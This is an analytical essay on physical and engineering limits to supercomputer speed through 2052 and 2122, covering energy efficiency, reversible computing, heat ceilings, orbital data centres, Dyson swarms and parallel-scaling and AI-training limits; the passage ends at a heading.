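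The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continued from 2023, conventional chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2044, or between 2037 and 2050 if the limit is within one standard deviation of that estimate. If the distribution is right, there is about a 10% chance that they could keep up this pace until 2052.

The central limit lowers the earlier projection for an AI machine that uses 9 gigawatts from 2030 onward and becomes 1.34 times as efficient each year. To match that projection in 2052, the machine would have to perform 1.4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per joule, nearly five times the limit. If its efficiency stops at the limit, its estimated Linpack speed falls from 5 × 10^23 to about 10^23 FLOPS.

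The limit also affects price forecasts. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and electricity for five years of continuous use costs about $3,000. Electricity is therefore a minor expense today, but it would become a major one if hardware kept getting cheaper. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10^22 16-bit operations at the central limit. Cotra assumed that prices would eventually level off at 10^24 operations per dollar, which would require much cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

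A different kind of chip is quite possible within thirty years. The estimate excludes analog computing, carbon nanotubes, moving data by light instead of wires, and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. Several of these could reduce the energy used by wires, which is the largest use of energy in present chips. The estimate also assumes that chips will still discard the energy stored in their circuits.

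### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. Landauer thought this would only delay the erasure, because a machine that kept every intermediate result would eventually run out of memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can clear its intermediate results without erasing them. It keeps a record of each step as it calculates, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs every step backwards. This returns the record to its blank state, leaving only the input and the answer.

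To run backwards, a computer needs gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT described such gates around 1980. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs. Toffoli gates and a supply of fixed bits are enough to build any digital circuit.

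The circuits must also recover the energy stored in their wires. In a conventional gate, charge rushes in at full voltage, and resistance turns much of its energy into heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about

(RC ÷ t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss tenfold. The voltage then falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the power supply for the next operation. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

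Reversible computing saves energy by running more slowly. When each operation takes twice as long, it loses half as much energy, so a chip doing half as many operations draws a quarter of the power. The same power supply can then run four chips, for twice the original total speed. Total speed at fixed power grows with the square root of the number of chips, so a tenfold gain takes a hundred times as much hardware. Leakage eventually ends the gains, because slower operations leak for longer. Reversible computing is attractive only where chips are cheap compared with electricity, and the H100 is expensive compared with the electricity it uses.

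Undoing intermediate results takes further time and memory. Bennett's first scheme stores a record of every step. In 1989 he published a scheme that uses less memory but does more work, by dividing the calculation into segments and repeatedly computing, using and then undoing intermediate checkpoints. Each doubling of the number of segments triples the work. A calculation of 1,024 segments takes about 59,000 segment runs, 58 times the original work, but holds only about eleven checkpoints at once. Rounding also needs special treatment, because it normally discards the last digits of each result.

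Correcting errors also takes energy, because the machine must eventually erase the information about what went wrong. If one gate operation in ten billion fails at random, the machine must erase at least about 3.5 × 10^-9 bits per operation. That is more than eight orders of magnitude below one bit per operation, so a reliable reversible computer could in principle use far less energy than the ordinary limit. Nobody has found a fixed minimum energy for reversible computing in general.

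Reversible computing hardware is still at an early stage. Michael Frank built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and later continued the work at Sandia National Laboratories. According to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, conventional efficiency gains will soon slow because engineers have already made the easy ones, and further progress would require reversible computing. The laboratory's results reported in that article came from simulated circuits.

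Frank now works for Vaire, a London company whose first test chip is called Ice River. Its main novelty, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, is an on-chip power supply that swings energy back and forth like a pendulum. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. If each factor is the ratio of a conventional circuit's energy use to Ice River's, the capacitors save 44% and the adder saves 29%. The adder's saving agrees with the figure of about 30% that TechRadar reports, and the capacitors' saving is near the 50% that Vaire thought possible when Kahn (2025) described its early tests.

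The adder is the more relevant result because it performs logic. Its 1.41-fold gain equals about sixteen months of ordinary progress in graphics chips. Ice River uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, a generation that reached the market in 2012. Hannah Earley, Vaire's technology chief, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the power supply. A second chip is meant to improve the logic and compete on performance, power and area. Ice River is evidence that energy recovery works in an ordinary silicon process, but it provides little evidence about whether a whole reversible processor would be worth building.

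Reversible computing therefore deserves only a small weight in a forecast for 2052, when it would have to beat mature conventional chips on cost. It matters a great deal for 2122, because treating the Landauer limit as a ceiling for that year means assuming that nobody makes reversible computing practical in almost a century.

### Bounds that hold for any matter

Some limits apply to every physical system, reversible or not. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved one for speed. A system's energy determines how quickly it can change from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. If E is the average energy above the lowest the system can have, and h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), then

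changes per second ≤ 4E ÷ h

The limit for memory comes from work on black holes that Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied such bounds to an imaginary computer of one kilogram and one litre in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so

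4 × 9 × 10^16 ÷ (6.6 × 10^-34) = 5 × 10^50 operations per second

To use all that energy for computing, the machine would have to turn its whole mass into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd calculated that this radiation could store around 10^31 bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound permits. It would shine about as brightly as the Sun, and without a constant supply of new energy it would be gone in less than a billionth of a second. In 2002 Lloyd calculated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits since the Big Bang.

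These bounds hardly constrain a forecast for 2122. Suppose each FLOP takes 10,000 elementary changes of state, so a machine with 10^42 FLOPS makes 10^46 changes a second. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, the machine then needs at least 1.7 × 10^12 joules, the energy in about 18 milligrams of matter. Any large computer contains far more energy than that, but nearly all of it is in atomic nuclei, and no known design could use it for computing.

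The quantum bound applies to the energy a computer has, whereas the Landauer limit applies to the energy it gives off as heat. A perfectly reversible machine could in principle keep reusing the same energy. For a machine that erases bits, heat becomes a problem long before the quantum bound does. If the 10^42 FLOPS machine erased 10,000 bits per operation at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10^25 watts, about 8% of the Sun's output.

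The computer scientist Igor Markov made a more general argument of this kind in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014). He reviewed limits on manufacturing, energy, physical space, the effort of design and testing, and algorithms, and separated the loose limits from the tight ones. A loose limit such as Lloyd's is correct but too far from any real machine to guide an engineer. Tighter limits come from materials, wires, cooling and the difficulty of checking a design with billions of parts. Markov also suggested that when a promising new technology keeps running into practical difficulties, an unidentified limit may be the cause.

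The energy figures support Markov. Ho and colleagues' central limit for 64-bit arithmetic is at least twenty times below what the Landauer limit permits for conventional designs, and most of the difference comes from wires and overhead. But Markov also described how engineers got around earlier limits. For instance, they print chip features much smaller than the wavelength of the light they use, which once looked impossible. Tight limits usually depend on a particular technology, so they are most useful over a few decades, while that technology is still in use. The CMOS limit is therefore a good reason to lower a forecast for 2052, but a much weaker reason to lower one for 2122.

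### Why FLOPS does not measure quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and its basic operations are reversible until someone measures the result. It can solve certain problems, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer, but each step is slower and is not a floating-point operation.

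Converting a quantum computer's speed to FLOPS gives absurd results. Describing the state of 50 qubits in full takes 2^50, or about 10^15, numbers, and one quantum operation can change all of them. An ordinary computer might need 10^15 or more arithmetic operations to simulate that one operation, and twice as many for each extra qubit. Describing 300 qubits takes 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe, but measuring them yields only 300 bits.

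The same difficulty arises with Linpack. A quantum algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009 can solve some systems of linear equations in exponentially fewer steps, but it leaves the solution encoded in a quantum state. Reading out all 37.6 million unknowns in LineShine's test would take so many repeated runs that the advantage would disappear. Quantum machines are therefore unlikely to set the record that Metaculus asked about. If they take over much of the work of supercomputers by 2122, the Linpack record could stay low even as scientists solve harder problems.

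## How much power and heat Earth, orbit and the Sun allow

The efficiency limits in the last section, combined with the power a machine can draw, determine its maximum speed. For 2052 the difficulty is supplying enough electricity, but later in the century removing the heat becomes the harder problem.

### Power for a yottascale machine in 2052

KAIROS, the most efficient machine on the June 2026 list, performs 7.3 × 10^10 64-bit operations per joule. A yottascale machine with the same efficiency would need

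10^24 ÷ (7.3 × 10^10) = 1.4 × 10^13 watts

That is 14 terawatts, about 70% of the power humanity now uses in every form, so the forecast depends on better efficiency.

| Efficiency in 2052 | Gain over KAIROS | Power for 10^24 FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 | 14 terawatts |
| Growth at the rate since late 2023, 4.5% a year | 3 | 4.3 terawatts |
| Growth of 23% a year | 200 | 68 gigawatts |
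| Central limit for present transistor technology | 250 | 55 gigawatts |
| Enough to run on 9 gigawatts | 1,500 | 9 gigawatts |

With a 200-fold gain, the machine would still use more electricity than France does on average and about 66 times as much as today's largest AI campus. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $60 billion a year.

Ho and colleagues' distribution for the limit of present technology implies about a 55% chance that conventional chips can ever be efficient enough to run a yottascale machine on 68 gigawatts. The chance is about 13% for 9 gigawatts, the size Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030. Both probabilities assume that energy rises with the square of precision. If doubling the precision only doubles the energy, the central estimate of the efficiency limit is four times higher, and a yottascale machine would need about 14 gigawatts.

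Yottascale is therefore physically possible by 2052, but the builders would need chips close to the limit of present technology, or a new kind of chip, and at least ten times the power of today's largest campus devoted to 64-bit arithmetic. The Pro who gave yottascale a 75% chance was relying on both within 26 years, which is another reason to think that figure is too high, even before considering grid connections and finance.

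### Earth's heat ceiling

Nearly all the power a computer uses turns into heat. The planet can lose extra heat only by warming, because a warmer surface radiates more. Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so 5 × 10^14 watts of heat would add about one watt per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about four times that effect, and the usual central estimate is that a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3°C. One watt per square metre would therefore warm it by roughly 0.75°C.

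Humanity's current energy use adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, so this allowance is about 26 times current use. It reflects a choice about how much warming to accept, not a physical threshold, but ten times the allowance would warm the planet by 7°C or more.

Multiplying the allowance by operations per joule gives a ceiling on the combined speed of all the computers on Earth. The last two columns of the table show the year the Linpack record would reach that ceiling if it grew steadily from LineShine's score in June 2026.

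| Energy assumption | Operations per joule | Ceiling in FLOPS | Year at 1.53 a year | Year at 1.74 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit for present transistors | 1.8 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^27 | 2079 | 2066 |
| Landauer limit, 800,000 bits erased per FLOP | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^29 | 2086 | 2072 |
| Landauer limit, 100,000 bits | 3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^30 | 2091 | 2076 |
| Landauer limit, 10,000 bits | 3 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^31 | 2096 | 2080 |
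| Landauer limit, 64 bits | 5 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^33 | 2108 | 2089 |

A reasonable estimate of the ceiling for very good machines that still erase information is 10^30 to 10^31 FLOPS. Performance would reach 10^31 FLOPS in about 2095 if it grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, or in about 2079 if it grew by a factor of 1.74.

Allowing ten times as much heat, or a tenth as much, moves these dates by only 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and 4.2 years at the faster one. If the largest machine could use only 1% of the world's heat allowance, it would reach its limit about eleven years earlier at the slower rate and eight years earlier at the faster one.

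The growth rate matters much more. If the record grows by a factor of 1.38 a year, the average since 2013, it would reach 10^31 in 2117. At 1.3 it would take until about 2138, and at 1.19, the rate since 2022, until about 2194. The heat ceiling affects the 2122 forecast only if the record grows by an average factor of more than about 1.36 a year.

Solar power could raise the ceiling somewhat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Running a computer on solar panels adds heat only to the extent that the panels are darker than the ground they cover. But producing 5 × 10^14 watts with 20%-efficient panels would take about 13 million square kilometres, or 9% of the world's land. Covering all the land would provide only about ten times more power.

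The Pro who worked from growth rates had a median forecast of 3 × 10^36 FLOPS for 2122, which is 300,000 times the ceiling of 10^31 FLOPS. If the lower half of that forecast is shaped like a bell curve, about 70% of its probability lies above the ceiling. Exceeding the ceiling would require either reversible computing or computers somewhere other than Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies plan to put computers in orbit to get cheap, constant power rather than to limit heating on Earth. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it stays in sunlight nearly all the time. According to Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a panel in such an orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at mid-latitude on the ground. Forethought's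 *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives a gain of three to five times over a good site on Earth.

Google's Suncatcher project would fly satellites close together and link them by laser. The study describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The researchers also put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam to test whether it would survive the radiation in orbit. Its memory first showed irregularities at nearly three times the dose expected over five years. The researchers left cooling, repairs and fast links to the ground for later work, including prototype missions in space.

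SpaceX has a much larger plan, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, in January 2026, and the FCC approved the application on 25 November, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). SpaceX must put one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and all by November 2040. The company calls the constellation Starmind, and Nvidia announced a computing platform for it on 1 December, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

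SpaceX published the design of AI1, its first data center satellite, in June. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* gives the satellite's average computing power as 120 kilowatts, about the same as one rack of AI chips on the ground. A million of these satellites would use 120 gigawatts, nearly twice as much as the 68-gigawatt yottascale machine, but the delays between satellites in many different orbits would make it hard for them to work as one computer. SpaceX expects to launch the first prototypes in early 2027, according to Notebookcheck.

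Forethought also describes a smaller project, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which has 12 working satellites and has run an Alibaba language model in orbit. Another, the American start-up Starcloud, depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, had told investors to stay away if they doubted that Starship would work. Starship was still making test flights in November.

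#### Cooling without air or water

A satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it. The heat that a surface radiates per square metre is

emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × (temperature in kelvin)^4

where emissivity, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface radiates. AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiator. If both faces radiate with an emissivity of 0.9, shedding 120 kilowatts requires a temperature of about 48°C, ignoring sunlight and warmth from Earth. That is a reasonable temperature for cooling chips.

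The International Space Station's main cooling system needs 422 square metres to reject 70 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Tom's Hardware. AI1 would have to shed 6.6 times as much heat per square metre. Running the radiators hotter would help greatly, since the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of their temperature, but their weight is also a problem. Forethought estimates that new carbon-fibre panels could reject 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for the space station's, and would make up only 2–5% of the cost of an orbital data centre. Nobody has yet used radiators with that performance on the scale required.

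Based on the same figures, a yottascale machine in orbit would need about 570,000 AI1 satellites, with about 62 square kilometres of radiators, even after a 200-fold gain in efficiency. Quartz (2026) gives the output of AI1's solar panels as 250 watts per square metre, so the machine would also need about 270 square kilometres of panels.

#### Launch costs and critics

The case for putting computers in orbit depends on cheaper launches. Michigan Public estimates the present cost at $1,000 per kilogram, and Forethought estimates it at $1,500. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think $200 is plausible by the mid-2030s. If SpaceX keeps improving at its past rate, reaching that price would take about 1,800 Starship flights. At $200 per kilogram, launching solar-powered satellites would cost $810 to $7,500 per kilowatt for each year they operate, depending on their design. American data centres pay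 $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for power.

Forethought compares the full cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Where the computers are | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

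The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every case, so even free launches and free power would save only about a third of the cost on Earth. That saving is small in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. Orbit would matter more if a shortage of power or permits prevented building on the ground.

Estimates of the satellites' weight also differ. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a claim by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, that implies 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which would cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 Starship flights in 2031 carry only about 4 gigawatts. At 150 tonnes per flight, that is 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, four times Musk's figure. The scenario's 4 gigawatts compare with perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on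 the ground by 2030.

Chips that fail in orbit would not be repaired. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9% of its computing capacity a year, and that replacing the lost capacity means buying and launching about 40% more supporting hardware over five years. If the satellites themselves last five years, as Starlink's do, keeping a million in orbit means launching 200,000 a year. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne, each AI1 satellite would weigh about 1.7 tonnes, so replacements alone would fill more than six Starships a day.

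Amazon, a competitor in satellite internet, told the FCC that SpaceX would need "centuries" to build its million-satellite constellation, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026), which quotes CNBC. At 5,000 satellites a year, the job would take two centuries, and most of the satellites would wear out long before the last one was launched. Amazon is therefore assuming that SpaceX never achieves the high launch rate its plan depends on.

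Collisions are another risk. Metaculus reports that forecasters answering a separate question about space launches saw about a 10% risk by 2052 of Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from each collision causes more collisions.

Orbital computing may become a large industry in the 2030s, but it does little to raise the limits on the largest computer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect terawatts of computing to fit in the dawn-dusk band of low orbits. Even ten terawatts would be a fiftieth of Earth's heat allowance. People would have to build computers around the Sun to use much more power than Earth can tolerate.

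### Using the Sun's output

Another Pro's base case for 2122 goes up to about 10^42 FLOPS. At the Landauer limit, with 10,000 bits erased per operation, a machine that fast would use about 8% of the 3.8 × 10^26 watts that the Sun emits. If it ran on Earth, its heat would raise the surface to more than 30,000°C, over five times as hot as the surface of the Sun. A much less efficient machine would need more power than the Sun emits.

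| Efficiency | Power for 10^42 FLOPS | Compared with the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 1.4 × 10^31 watts | 36,000 times |
| Central limit for present transistors | 6 × 10^28 watts | 150 times |
| Landauer limit, 800,000 bits erased per FLOP | 2 × 10^27 watts | 6 times |
| Landauer limit, 10,000 bits | 2.9 × 10^25 watts | 8% |
| Landauer limit, 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^23 watts | 0.05% |

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of its light. A solid shell would be unstable, so most later designs are for a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the star.

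#### How to build a swarm

The Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how people might build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun from the planet Mercury. The swarm would power launches to other galaxies, as part of their study of how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. The collectors are mainly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

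Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Their energy runs machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where factories turn it into more collectors. The new collectors beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight becomes useful power at Mercury;
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram;
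- half the material is suitable for collectors;
- making the collectors and moving them into place takes five years.

Near Mercury, a square kilometre of solar collectors receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, that is enough to lift 34 kilograms of material off the planet each second, or 5 billion kilograms in five years, which would make nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Because each generation of collectors would help build a much larger one, they calculate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

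At an efficiency of one third, a machine with 10^42 FLOPS would need about 22% of the Sun's light, and its collectors would have about half the mass of the Moon. Building only this part of the swarm would save just a year or two, because the swarm would grow so fast at the end.

#### The best temperature for a swarm that computes

A colder computer can erase more bits with each joule, so it might seem best to put the swarm far from the Sun. The astronomer Jason Wright examined this trade-off. For a complete swarm at the Landauer limit, Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives

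bits erased per second = (4/3) × L ÷ (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the star's output, T the temperature of the swarm's outer surface and T* the temperature of the star's surface. The factor 4/3 is there because radiation carries away a third more entropy than ordinary heat flow at the same temperature. The last factor is the largest share of the starlight's energy that any engine could use.

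A swarm at Mercury's distance would have a temperature of about 630 kelvin, and one at Earth's distance about 390 kelvin. With 10,000 bits erased per FLOP, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^42 FLOPS at Mercury's distance and 1.3 × 10^43 FLOPS at Earth's. The swarm at Earth's distance would therefore be 1.7 times as fast, but would need 6.7 times as much material to surround the Sun. Doubling the mass of a large swarm adds only about 20% to its speed.

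Wright concludes that builders with limited material should put it as close to the star as the equipment can stand, because the stronger light there more than makes up for the loss of efficiency. Today's chips could not work at 630 kelvin (about 360°C), so a real swarm might have to be larger and cooler than the ideal one.

Wright also considered a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells in which each outer shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. At the Landauer limit, the inner shells add no computing, because the total depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. With imperfect engines, extra shells reduce the total. Extra shells could help computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit and whose energy use doesn't depend on temperature.

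The Sun's power output limits machines that erase information to about 10^43 FLOPS. If the record reached 10^42 FLOPS and kept growing by a factor of 1.74 a year, it would reach that limit in less than five years.

#### Could anyone build it by 2122?

The argument in favour rests on self-replication. A 31-year project could start as late as 2090 and still finish by 2122, and anything that keeps copying itself can grow enormously in a few dozen doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter once the replication cycle works. Living things already copy themselves from raw materials, and NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980. The Metaculus forecasters who considered space launches in 2122 expected large space colonies by then and mentioned self-replicating probes as a possibility.

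Wright estimated in 2023 that solar panels in orbit blocked about 10^-19 of the Sun's light. To block 22% by 2122, their area would have to grow by about 55% a year for almost a century. Computing speed has grown at close to that rate on average since 1945, but nobody has sustained such growth in heavy construction for anywhere near that long.

The 31-year estimate also counts only from when a fully automated industry is ready to work on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg treat self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence as plausible "over the next few millennia", so the estimate is far from a forecast. It also assumes that making and placing each collector takes five years. If this took fifteen years, the project would last most of a century.

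Heat may be a more serious obstacle. thequantummilkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises the plan on this point, and a rough calculation supports the objection. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If most of the lifting happens in four years, it needs about 1.4 × 10^22 watts, and processing and losses take nine times as much. If 1% of the power for processing and losses stayed on Mercury as heat, the surface would be hot enough to boil iron.

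With lighter collectors, the builders would have to lift far less material and could work more slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that most of each mirror could be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Such a film would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, 500 times less than they allow for. But the swarm also needs computers and radiators. At AI1's 70 watts per kilogram, satellites using 2.9 × 10^25 watts would weigh more than Mercury, so the equipment would have to become much lighter as well as vastly more efficient.

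Reaching 10^42 FLOPS by 2122 is therefore physically possible without reversible computing, but the probability is small. It would require computers close to the Landauer limit and a self-replicating industry in space by about 2090, and nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock.

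## One large machine or many small ones

In one Pro's base case for 2122, unified machines grow to roughly 10^42 FLOPS before distributed systems become the better choice. But a machine that fast would need so much power that its processors would have to orbit the Sun, where signals between them would take minutes. Any switch to distributed systems would therefore have to happen long before 10^42 FLOPS. The balance between large and small machines has already shifted once, when microprocessors replaced mainframes.

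### When bigger was cheaper

In the 1940s Herbert Grosch, of IBM's laboratory at Columbia University, proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. By Grosch's law, a $4 million machine does four times the work of a $2 million one, so it can replace four of them at half the total cost. Surveys of computers from the 1950s and 1960s roughly fitted the rule, although IBM dominated the market and may have set its prices to match. Universities and companies bought one mainframe and shared it among many users.

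The microprocessor ended this advantage. A chip factory spreads the cost of a design over millions of identical copies, so by the 1980s a small computer offered cheaper arithmetic than a mainframe. Supercomputer designers also turned to mass-produced processors in the 1990s. Today's largest machines are thus collections of small ones, and LineShine has 45,360 such processors. A unified system's main remaining advantage is fast communication between its processors.

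### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Adding processors speeds up only the work that they can share. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out how severe this limit can be. If a fraction s of a program must run on one processor and the rest divides evenly among N processors, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose 1% of a program's work can't be divided among processors. A thousand processors then run the program 91 times faster than one processor, and a million run it just under 100 times faster, which is the limit for any number of processors.

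LineShine reaches 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack with 13.79 million cores. Work that is not shared among the cores can make up at most about two parts in 100 million of the total, because that much would account for the entire loss. Végh treated this fraction as nearly fixed and so wrongly predicted a ceiling on Linpack scores.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied to Amdahl in 1988. People with a larger machine usually solve a larger problem, he argued, and most of the additional work can be shared. If s is now the unshared fraction of the running time on the large machine, then

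scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × N

With 1% unshared time and a thousand processors, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 990, and Amdahl's gives 91. The formulas are consistent because Amdahl's applies to someone who wants tomorrow's weather forecast sooner, and Gustafson's to someone who wants a more detailed forecast in the same time.

Linpack suits Gustafson's argument well because owners choose the number of equations, n. The number of operations grows with n³ but the stored data only with n², so larger problems need less communication per operation, though they also take longer. If a yottascale machine had as much memory per FLOPS as LineShine and used the same share of it, its Linpack run would last about four months, compared with four and a half hours for LineShine.

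### The speed of light

Light travels 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. In optical fibre it moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 5 millionths of a second to travel a kilometre and about 0.1 seconds to go halfway round the Earth. Light takes 500 seconds to reach Earth from the Sun, so a message across the width of Earth's orbit would take 1,000 seconds, or 3 trillion processor cycles.

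Delay already matters inside a single building. A message between two parts of a modern supercomputer takes about a millionth of a second, and light could travel only 300 metres in that time. Better network equipment can therefore reduce the delay across a large machine hall only by a modest factor.

Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, calculated how much this matters for different programs. They treated a computer as a continuous material with processing power, memory and bandwidth spread evenly through it. The running time is then

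time = data moved ÷ bandwidth + operations ÷ speed + distance ÷ speed of light

Using more of the material shortens the first two parts but lengthens the third. Beyond a certain size, adding hardware makes the program slower.

They applied the formula to an imaginary sheet of Nvidia A100 chips laid edge to edge, and then to a sheet with a billion times the computing density. The denser sheet was only about a thousand times faster on two common scientific methods, the conjugate gradient method and the fast Fourier transform, because both repeatedly combine information from the whole machine. Matrix multiplication, the main work in Linpack, kept improving because each result depends on only a small part of the data.

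The thousandfold figure follows from the geometry. A denser sheet can do the same work in a smaller area, which shortens the distances. But the shortest possible time falls only with the cube root of the density, so a sheet a billion times denser can be at most a thousand times faster.

The model is deliberately optimistic. For conjugate gradients it predicts 73 petaflops for Fugaku and 62 for Frontier, but their measured HPCG scores were 16 and 14. It ranks the two machines correctly but overestimates both speeds more than fourfold. Gustafson's reply also applies here, because by the same geometry a problem a thousand times larger could run at a hundred times the speed, though it would take ten times as long. The speed of light therefore limits a machine's total FLOPS much less strictly than it limits how quickly the machine can finish a given simulation.

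### Limits on one AI training run

AI training has its own steps that must happen in order. The model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers it learns) before starting the next batch. Within each batch, the data must pass through the model's layers one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run can be under these constraints.

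They assumed 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens (short pieces of text) and a minimum of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, so

shortest time per batch = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

A training run can process about 2.2 billion batches, or 9 × 10^15 tokens, in three months. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 4 × 10^14 parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and a larger run can't finish in three months even with more chips.

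Moving data becomes a problem much sooner. With H100 chips and ordinary networks, efficiency drops noticeably beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Over three months, that is a sustained 2.5 × 10^21 FLOPS, only a few times the theoretical speed of today's largest AI campuses. The absolute limit corresponds to about 3 × 10^24 FLOPS. Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic.

These thresholds depend heavily on the batch size, because the maximum run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. The DeepSeek-V3 model used batches of up to 63 million tokens. At that batch size, the absolute limit rises about 250-fold, to 6 × 10^33 FLOP. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most favourable case, the limit is 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and a run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

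Hardware offers less room for improvement. Cutting every delay to a tenth and giving all chips the fastest short-range links would let efficient runs reach about 5 × 10^31 FLOP. These limits apply to a single training run, so a larger machine could still do several runs at once.

Their calculation leaves out chip failures, which are a practical reason to avoid tight coupling. If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated such a machine in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

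| How the 1.2 million chips are organised | Time spent on useful work |
|---|---|
| One group that stops at every failure | 27% |
| One group that can drop its broken parts | 58% |
| Eight independent groups | 88% |
| Sixteen independent groups | 93% |

The assumed failure rate is deliberately demanding, so these percentages aren't predictions for a real site. But at any failure rate, dividing a machine into independent groups makes each group about as reliable as a machine of the group's size. Owners therefore have a reason to loosen the coupling even when all the chips are in one building.

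### Folding@home

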